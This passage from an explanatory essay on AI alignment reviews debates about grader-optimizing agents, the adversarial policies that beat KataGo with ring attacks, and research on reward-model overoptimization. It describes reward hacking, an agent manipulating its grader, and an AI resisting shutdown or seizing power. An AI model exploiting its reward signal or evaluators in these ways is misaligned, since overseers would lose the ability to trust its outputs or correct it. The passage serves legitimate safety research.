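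Another of his essays describes value-child's morning at school. His friends are talking about the video game Fortnite, and he predicts that if he stays he will daydream about it in his maths class. So he walks off to discuss a homework problem. He never looks for the plan he would rate as the most hard-working.

The same kind of foresight is supposed to protect an AI that wants diamonds. Suppose it can either improve its methods of making them or examine every imaginable plan. It predicts that the second option would turn up a plan that fools it and leads to few diamonds, so it improves its methods. A reader suggested that value-child could still make a fatal mistake, such as learning a little neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that such mistakes could happen, but said that evaluation-child, unlike value-child, is *looking*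 for plans that he overrates.

Turner's sketch of a program for such an agent makes the difference look smaller. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five changes at a time, and accepts a change if the diamond shard scores the result higher. It stops when it can't find an improvement. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out, but as written, the program moves towards high scores in small steps. Its starting point and the changes it considers protect it from plans that the shard overrates. A program that generates more inventive changes, or considers more of them, will find more of these plans.

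### Planning with values that contain mistakes

Several well-known designs explicitly search for high scores. In actor-critic training, one network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow, and training adjusts a second network, the actor, towards actions that the critic rates highly. In tree search, a program looks several moves ahead, uses a value network to score the positions it could reach, and picks the most promising move. One of Turner's readers argued that such a planner will find the value network's mistakes even though nobody told it to look for them.

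The reader illustrated this with "liemonds", imaginary fake diamonds that an agent's values don't distinguish from real ones and that are much easier to make. A defender of Turner replied that an agent trained on real diamonds would learn how people make diamonds and use that knowledge to get more of them. It would have no reason to ask how to make liemonds. The reader answered with the example of a person who values saving lives and thinks of freezing people's heads so that a computer can run their minds later. The person learned to value lives without ever encountering anything like this, and by the standard of passing on genes it is an absurd loophole, because a simulated mind has none. Yet the person isn't trying to fool anyone. A clever agent looking for new ways to get what it values can arrive at odd borderline cases of a concept without aiming for them.

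Separating two kinds of mistake resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose an agent wants a million dollars. It could tamper with its own memory so that it believes it has the money, but it would reject this plan because it predicts that it wouldn't actually have the money. It could also print a million dollars in forged notes. If its training left it unable to see what is wrong with forged notes, it would predict the outcome correctly and still rate the plan highly. Turner's argument works for the first plan and for other cases where the agent can foresee that it would be deceived, but not for the second, because by the agent's own standard there is no mistake to foresee.

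The most persistent critic of Turner's essays focused on how an agent would acquire the second kind of mistake. A trainer might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because she took them for real ones, and the agent might learn to value pictures, which begins as a judge error. Or she might reward only real diamonds, and the agent might make a model error by learning to value pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with quartz. The mother could likewise end up with a value-child who values doing difficult things, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

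Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right. One person might be fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An agent that cares about evaluations of diamonds might make none. This is a fair reply to the claim that every imperfection is fatal, but it doesn't show that the imperfections training produces will be harmless. For example, an agent might learn to prefer transparent rocks and make quartz instead of diamonds.

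His supporters also see a danger that only grader-optimizers have. Even if training goes as intended, evaluation-child will want to manipulate his mother if that earns him better marks. The critic replied that if everything went as intended, the grader would be perfect and there would be nothing to exploit, so the comparison should be between a flawed grader and flawed values. That seems right, but Turner still has a useful point about degree. An agent that studies its grader in order to exploit it will probably find more flaws than an agent that runs into them while doing something else.

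The critic also expected that near-future AI systems will mostly have goals of their own rather than seek a grader's approval. Engineers would still need good judges and ways to find errors during training, because that is how an agent gets the right goals. Turner's design could reduce the pressure on a value model after training, but it doesn't remove the need for correct labels.

### Values that only have to rule things out

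The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the question in a review of one of the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that if an AI optimises the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values, the result will be close to worthless, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. He proposes building one that follows instructions and refuses to do things like seize power or resist being shut down.

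Carlsmith thinks that refusing is more like classifying than maximising. As in the dispute over faces, a concept of a cat can be good enough to recognise cats in new photographs without being good enough to maximise. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action imaginable. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. That AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

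An AI that searches hard for something else may still find cases that the rule gets wrong. Suppose a company tells an AI to maximise profit within the law. It considers 10,000 illegal schemes, each more profitable than any legal plan, and fails to recognise one in 1,000 as illegal. About ten schemes get through, and the AI picks one. It never tried to fool its own sense of legality, but its search for profit had the same effect. Soares makes the same point about patched goals. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is giving the rule the right weight, because an AI might break a weak rule when enough is at stake, and an overwhelming one could make it too cautious to be useful.

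Carlsmith's answer relies partly on limiting what the AI can do. If only a few routes to power are open, the AI has to recognize only those few as forbidden, and the risk of failure can also deter it. He is therefore most hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, which he wants people to use for safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to face unfamiliar situations all the time, because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable, since developers could increase an AI's abilities while it has no dangerous options and test it thoroughly before giving it any. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

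Researchers interpret the evidence from current language models differently. In one exchange, a participant said that Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in 2024, seems to care about human values in a surprisingly wide range of situations, including ones very unlike its training. He took this as a modest reason for hope and suggested that such systems could help with safety research as long as they "don't search too hard against their own values". Others cited the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-4o as evidence that training still produces bizarre behaviour. They added that people can still check most of what these models do, so good behaviour now is weak evidence of how systems that nobody can supervise would behave.

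### Evidence that could settle it

An experiment could compare the two designs. Researchers would give one agent a learned goal and train another to seek high grades from a model of the same goal. They would plant the same errors in the goal and the model, let the agents plan for longer and longer, and measure the true results. If the grade-seeker's results collapsed while the other agent's kept improving, Turner's distinction would matter in practice. If both agents' results collapsed at about the same search depth, his critics would be right that the values an agent plans with must withstand its own search.

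The test should include both kinds of mistake, since an agent that avoids being deceived may still accept quartz. To test Carlsmith's proposal, researchers would give an agent with fixed prohibitions longer and longer lists of tempting options. His view predicts that violations stay rare on realistic lists, while the nearest-unblocked argument predicts that they become common as the lists grow. Researchers can already run part of the first test on Go programs, because many of these programs plan by tree search over a learned value network, and the rules determine who has won.

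## Go positions that a superhuman program takes for wins

Go is a good place to look for the mistakes that Turner's critics worried about. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. You capture a connected group of your opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Because the rules determine the winner, judge error is impossible, and a program that rates a lost position as a win has made a model error.

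### How KataGo scores a position

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it in 2022. It learns only by playing against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it does this with about 50 times less computation than comparable programs. For any board position, KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The part of the network that estimates the chance of winning is KataGo's learned value model, which is trained to match the results of KataGo's games against itself.

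The computer scores every one of those games correctly, but who wins also depends on how both sides play. Suppose neither copy of KataGo can find the moves that capture a certain kind of weak group. The group survives, its owner wins, and the network learns that positions with such groups are good. Correct scoring may not fix this mistake if no opponent ever captures such a group.

Before each move, KataGo examines possible continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It follows a line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet, and the network estimates the chance of winning there. The search adds this estimate to the average for every earlier position on the line, then starts again from the current board. At KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

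V(c) + α × p(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimate for the positions examined after c, and p(c) is the probability the network gave to c. The search has examined N positions beyond the current one, of which n(c) come after c, and α sets the weight given to exploration. The second term favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search chooses the c with the lowest value of V(c) minus the same term, because the opponent wants KataGo to lose. If a line reaches the end of the game, the actual result replaces the network's estimate.

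Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it examines more than about 128 positions (called "visits") per move.

### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random settings. The attacker played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's moves. This required being able to run that network on any position, but the attacker never had access to the network's internal settings.

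A random network loses almost every game to a strong program and learns little from that, so the attacker's first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. Once it reached the strongest version, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. This worked in 247 of 250 test games. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move from losing by 86. Training the attacker took 20 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), compared with at least 15,000 for KataGo.

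The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early. The attacker lost every game against the patched program, so they trained a new attacker, which found a different weakness.

### A ring of stones that looks safe

The new attacker starts with rather poor moves and builds a small, doomed group in an area that KataGo then surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, and the attacker gradually surrounds it from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, as an amateur would. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of its stones. In the lecture slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2023) goes through a game that KataGo could still have won 17 moves before the capture.

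For most of such a game, KataGo's network puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the attacker captures the ring.

More search helps KataGo only a little. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for the attacker against KataGo without the passing rule. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
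|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. But KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a fast home computer. One reason may be that the danger lies many moves ahead. Even if only two moves were worth considering at each turn, the 17 moves before the capture in Gleave's example could be played in 131,072 ways, and the network's estimates along the way do little to guide the search to the right one.

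The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo because it has learned to reach positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from records of the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public Go server without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs, including FineArt, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

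The trained attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never played either program and its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs. Several programs that different teams trained separately therefore make the same mistake.

### Three defences

Researchers have tried to defend KataGo by adding positions from the attack to its training, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the type of network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested all three. For each defence, the table compares an existing attacker with one they trained specially. The first row shows the original attack on an undefended KataGo.

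| Defence | Old attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Defender's GPU-days | New attacker's GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% at 4,096 visits | 21,681 | 2,223 |
| Positions from the attack (KataGo of May 2024) | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 41,511 | 3,671 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 28,296 | 7,337 |
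| Different type of network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 563 | 2,632 |

The visit counts are for KataGo or the program that replaced it. Most of these attackers began as copies of earlier ones, and the last column includes the earlier attackers' training.

#### Positions from the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from hand-written positions in which the attack is under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This is adversarial training that needs no human labels, because the computer plays each game to the end and scores it.

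The training soon protected KataGo against the original attacker. A network from May 2023 won all 50 of its games against that attacker at 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against defended networks, and it learned to use a slightly different version of the ring. It won 47% of its games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues attacked a network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. One new attacker, which again used rings, won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. They trained another starting from an early attacker that hadn't yet learned to use rings, and it learned a new trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the attacker has arranged the board so that capturing it would repeat an earlier position,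 which the rules forbid. This attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits, though it does much worse against deeper searches.

KataGo's developer added positions from both attackers to the training data in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to make larger, oblong rings and won most of its games, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

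#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers wanted to preserve its strength in ordinary games, so they trained it on few positions from the attack. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some of that strength, and 18% of their training games were against the latest attacker. They trained KataGo until it stopped improving against that attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times.

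In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the current attacker at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker, which KataGo never trained against, beat the final version of KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. All nine attackers used rings, which varied in size, position and the group inside them.

The researchers also trained two attackers that had played no part in the nine rounds. These won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and both had stopped improving. The original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made a successful attack harder to find. How much harder is unclear, because the original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep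 search.

The defence made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary games. The undefended version won 66% of its games against the defended one, which was still much stronger than any human.

#### A different type of network

KataGo's developer suspected that the type of network was partly to blame. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. It may have learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. At 65,536 visits per move it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of its three games against professionals.

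The original attacker won a few games against this program without training against it. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games, again with rings. The program was more vulnerable to the original attacker late in its training than early on, even though it had become a much better player. It also misjudged a ring that the researchers set up on an 11-by-11 board, so the distance across a full-sized board can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues report that another group's combination of the two types of network was more robust but still vulnerable to ring positions.

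They now think self-play training is probably the cause. In self-play, KataGo's opponent is an exact copy with the same blind spot, so it seldom plays the moves that would expose it.

### What correct labels leave unsolved

Some of KataGo's adversarial training may have suffered from the same problem. When two copies of KataGo continue a game from a hand-written ring position, they may both miss the danger to the ring, and the network then trains on a misleading result. This can't be the whole explanation either, because in the nine rounds KataGo played against an attacker that could capture the ring, so the results reflected KataGo's mistakes.

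The larger problem was that KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training data but not slightly different ones. People see little difference between the rings, so someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all. The hand-written positions and the nine rounds removed only some of the positions that KataGo overrated, and the next search could find others. As in the earlier example of scored states, this only delayed the failure. Training the attacker for a further 293 GPU-days was enough to defeat the KataGo of May 2024.

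Finding the mistakes also took far more compute than correcting them. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Free, accurate labels don't reduce the compute needed to find mistakes. Tseng and colleagues want faster ways of training attackers, so that a defender can practise against many more kinds of attack. They also suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, and defences that let the program keep learning during an attack.

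Wang and colleagues noticed that attacking a defended network took more computing for each percentage point of win rate, and thought it plausible that with enough adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical. The two attackers that failed against deep search in the nine-round experiment are some evidence for this, but the ninth attacker and the successful attack on the KataGo of May 2024 are evidence that the defences are still far from that point. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues concluded that none of the three defences withstands an attacker that can adapt to it. They did not test the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May 2024, which might be harder to beat.

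### Where human values differ from Go

In several ways, Go should be an easy case for the defender. An attacker can only make legal moves, while a plan in the real world can change almost anything. KataGo is also far better than people at Go, whereas a model of human values is not far better than the people it learns from at judging what they value. Finally, Go is a contest, so playing well includes resisting an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

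The exact rule for winning gives KataGo another advantage, because it lets search correct the network. When KataGo searches far enough ahead to reach the ring's capture, its estimate changes, and at the end of the game the rules replace the estimate. An agent that plans with a model of human values has no such rule. It can predict a plan's consequences further into the future, but the same model still scores them, so searching further won't help an agent that mistakes quartz for diamonds. The model's labels also have to come from people, who can be wrong.

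But Go also gives the attacker an advantage, because it picks moves that lead to positions KataGo misjudges. An agent planning by itself may have no such opponent, so the Go results don't settle whether Turner was right that it can avoid states it overrates. KataGo's own search wasn't looking for positions that would fool its network, and searching more made it lose less often. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before them.

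*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that the danger depends on whether a system has both the ability and the incentive to exploit the model that evaluates it. The essay rates the incentive as low for a system that learns by imitating examples, because its training rewards it for matching them, and high for a policy trained with a reward model. Such a policy doesn't need to be clever or hostile to find outputs that the reward model overrates. The attacker that beat KataGo started as a random network and discovered the ring by playing many games and repeating what won.

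## Text that a reward model overrates when a language model is trained on it

When engineers train a language model against a reward model, the scores keep rising, but at some point the text starts to get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens and what makes it happen earlier or later.

### A large reward model plays the judge

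The measurement takes far more human judgments than anyone could afford to buy, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model instead of people. This model, which they called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for an earlier project. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers to users' instructions and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, which they called proxies, on these labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

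They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model's scores count as the truth in this experiment, judge error is impossible, and any answer that a proxy overrates is a model error.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as n grew.

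| n | Answer picked | Proxy's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single questions are as erratic as this one, and only averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. The last row also shows a weakness in the method, because the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer to the riddle. The gold model is itself learned and makes errors. Because it is the same type of network as the proxies, it may share some of their errors and understate the damage. Lambert, who teaches a course on training language models with human feedback, cautions that real reward models therefore go wrong somewhat differently from these proxies.

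### Two curves that rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far optimisation had moved the policy from the original. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original, averaged over the new policy's outputs. A policy that always gives one particular answer, which the original gave 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6. Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

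For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so the researchers plotted the gold score against d, the square root of KL. Two simple formulas fitted the averages well. In both, α is how fast the gold score rises at first and β is how fast the gains shrink.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope of the curve | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
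| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance where all the gain is gone | α / β | exp(α/β) |

The peak is where the slope is zero, and substituting that distance into the first row gives the score there. The optimised policy is no better than the original at twice the peak distance for best-of-n search, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Beyond that, it is worse than the original, while the proxy's score is still rising.

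The researchers chose the formulas by trying different shapes, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (a KL of 10). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

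If a proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, like the errors behind the optimiser's curse, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy's. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal effects. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen policies write very long answers for this reason in other experiments. They don't think their policies were capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

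### What moves the peak

Larger proxies are harder to exploit. Each time the number of parameters grows by the same factor, β falls by roughly the same amount, while α hardly changes with reinforcement learning. For example, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL of 7.4. If a larger proxy lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises by only about a third, to 1.79, but it moves to a KL of 20, so the policy can move much further from its starting point before the gold score begins to fall.

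More training data also raises the gold score and delays its fall, but no equally simple formula describes the effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Training on four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This mildly eases the worry that more capable policies will exploit the same reward model faster, though the comparison covers only two sizes, both very small by current standards.

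In these experiments, a KL penalty kept the policy at a lower KL but did not improve the gold score at any given KL, so stopping the training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues had some evidence that this result depends on the training settings.

KL is also a poor way to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n does for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

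### Checks with human comparisons and newer models

Lambert describes a related check that Anthropic ran in 2022 using human comparisons. Its researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored its outputs with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. This check detects errors that only the first model makes. If people in both halves of the data preferred flattery, both models would probably rate it highly, and the check would miss the error.

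The 2022 proxies were small, but size alone hasn't solved the problem. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that a trained attacker exposed errors in a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models and asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used the gold model to compare them in pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons.

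They first proved a limit for a simplified case in which the true values of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that M comparisons are available, that the policy may move by a KL of at most K, and that a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. Then

average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K in the formula limits how strongly the policy can favour good answers. The term with M limits how well it can identify them, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and the data contain no information about the rest. Once K exceeds the term with M, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm.

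In the experiments, gains grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The researchers tested best-of-n and a method that tilts the policy towards high-scoring answers, so the result is less informative about long reinforcement learning runs. The proof also assumes that somebody picks all the pairs of answers in advance, without knowing anything about which answers are good. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes breaks that assumption.

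### Low average error can hide a disaster

Engineers usually test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a reward model can do well on such a test and training on it can still produce a very bad policy.

Suppose answers are worth between 0 and 1. A reward model scores 99.9% of the answers in its data exactly right, and the best of these are worth 0.9. The other 0.1% are worth 0, but the model scores them 1. Its average error is only 0.001, yet a policy that maximises the model's score writes only worthless answers. If these answers were rarer in the data, the average error would be even smaller, but the policy would still write only them.

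Fluri and colleagues also proved that, for any given set of data that covers every possible answer, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. For instance, if each answer makes up at least 0.1% of the data and the average error is below 0.0001, no answer's score can be wrong by more than 0.1. The answer with the highest score is then at most 0.2 worse than the best one. But a language model can write so many different answers that almost all of them have a probability close to zero, so the average error would have to be impossibly small to guarantee a good policy.

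Keeping the policy close to its starting point gives only limited protection. If the original policy wrote worthless answers 0.1% of the time, a policy that writes only those answers can have a KL divergence from the original of just log 1,000, or about 6.9. The largest best-of-n search that Gao and colleagues ran reached a higher KL than this. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible under the usual penalties for moving away from the original policy.

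### When a KL limit fails completely

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even a very strict KL limit can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose a reward model's high scores are all errors, and the original policy's chance of writing an answer that scores above x is 1/x². A new policy usually behaves like the original but is designed to occasionally write one of these overrated answers.

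| Score x | Original chance of scoring above x | New chance | Rise in average score, at least about | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The average score rises from row to row while the KL falls, so a tighter KL limit doesn't stop the policy from getting arbitrarily high reward. In the last row, 999 out of 1,000 answers are as good as they were before training, and the reward model greatly overrates the other one.

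When errors follow a normal distribution, the same trick takes a large KL for a small gain. Raising the chance of a score above 10 to 10% has a KL of about 5 and adds only about 1 to the average. Shifting all the scores up by 1 has a KL of only 0.5, so the policy gets a higher average score for the same KL by improving its answers in general. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed like these, and independent of the true value, loosening the KL limit makes the policy's answers better and better.

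A quantilizer would block the heavy-tailed trick because it caps the factor by which any output can become more probable. In the last row, the trick makes an output a billion times more probable. A KL limit can allow this because it restricts only the average of the logarithm of that factor.

Kwa and colleagues also examined real reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where a policy moved a long way before it got worse. It is a warning about future sources of reward, which may have heavier tails. The example from Fluri and colleagues is more worrying for present models because it requires only a rare answer that scores a little higher than the good ones, not an enormous score.

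### Several reward models at once

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another that started from different random settings may not. Engineers can use a group of such models, called an ensemble, and lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. One method takes the lowest score in the group. Another takes the average and subtracts an amount that grows with the disagreement. Suppose three models give one answer 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 and another 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The second answer has the higher average, but taking the lowest score ranks it below the first, at 0.5 against 1.9.

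Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that gives this caution some theoretical support. It shows that a policy trained on the best estimate of the reward can fail, even though the estimate gets ever closer to the truth as data grow. A policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the right answers.

Coste and colleagues tested both methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their set-up resembled that of Gao and colleagues, but in some runs they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the ensembles almost eliminated the fall in the gold score and improved the final result by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles always reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without making the policy worse.

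Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic later that year in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models which do equally well on ordinary test data can score a policy's outputs very differently once the policy has been optimised against one of them. Ensembles reduced the problem. They worked better when each member had its own pretraining run, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, than when the members differed only in their later training. But some errors were common to every member. If every member overrates answers formatted as lists, their scores for such an answer agree, and the policy learns to write lists.

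The two results are compatible. An ensemble removes errors that depend on chance, and the gold-model experiments evidently contain many of those. It can't remove judge errors or errors that all its members share, such as the misjudgment of rings by separately trained Go programs.

### Whether fresh labels make robustness unnecessary

All these methods try to get more out of a fixed set of labels. Engineers can also collect new labels while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who worked on the Go attacks, debated with a reader of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* whether collecting labels this way makes a robust reward model unnecessary.

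The reader thought that repeated labelling could keep a reward model accurate enough. When a policy starts to exploit the reward model, people see the resulting text and mark it down, and the reward model improves. It only has to be right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible text. Each batch of labels permits a little more optimisation until the next batch arrives, and a reward model with many weaknesses just needs more labels. The reader added that larger models seem to need fewer labels, and that companies have every reason to keep reducing the cost.

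Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary training with human feedback. He thought that at worst the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He disagreed about how many labels would be needed. The number could grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task if people have to mark down most exploits one by one, but it might grow only linearly if the model generalises well from each correction. Adversarial training had left other kinds of model vulnerable, and he saw no reason why the mild form of it that occurs in training with human feedback should do better.

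He also expected the demand for labels to rise. Current training mostly brings out abilities that a language model already has from imitating human text. Making the model much better than people at something would require far longer training, and it could then find exploits faster than people can label them. The reader doubted this and suspected that a model already has to be cleverer than people to imitate them well.

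They disagreed most about whether an exploited reward model is dangerous or merely wasteful. The reader expected visible failures to appear early and companies to fix them. Gleave worried that even briefly rewarding bad behaviour could build up a part of the policy that works against its trainers. Later corrections might remove that part or make it harder to detect. Neither had direct evidence on this point, but both agreed that the scheme needs people who can't be fooled.

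The reader also mentioned direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts the policy to fit people's comparisons without a separate reward model, and thought it should remove the problem. Gleave guessed that it only made the problem less visible and suggested measuring it as Gao and colleagues had. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) did this for several methods of the same family, with GPT-4 comparing the answers in place of a gold model. Answer quality again rose and then fell, so Gleave seems to have been right. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, and a formula of the best-of-n type fitted them about equally well.

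### What repeated rounds of labelling achieve

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose engineers divide a distance d into k rounds and train a new proxy at the start of each. A round then covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. Adding up the k rounds gives

d(α − β log d + β log k)

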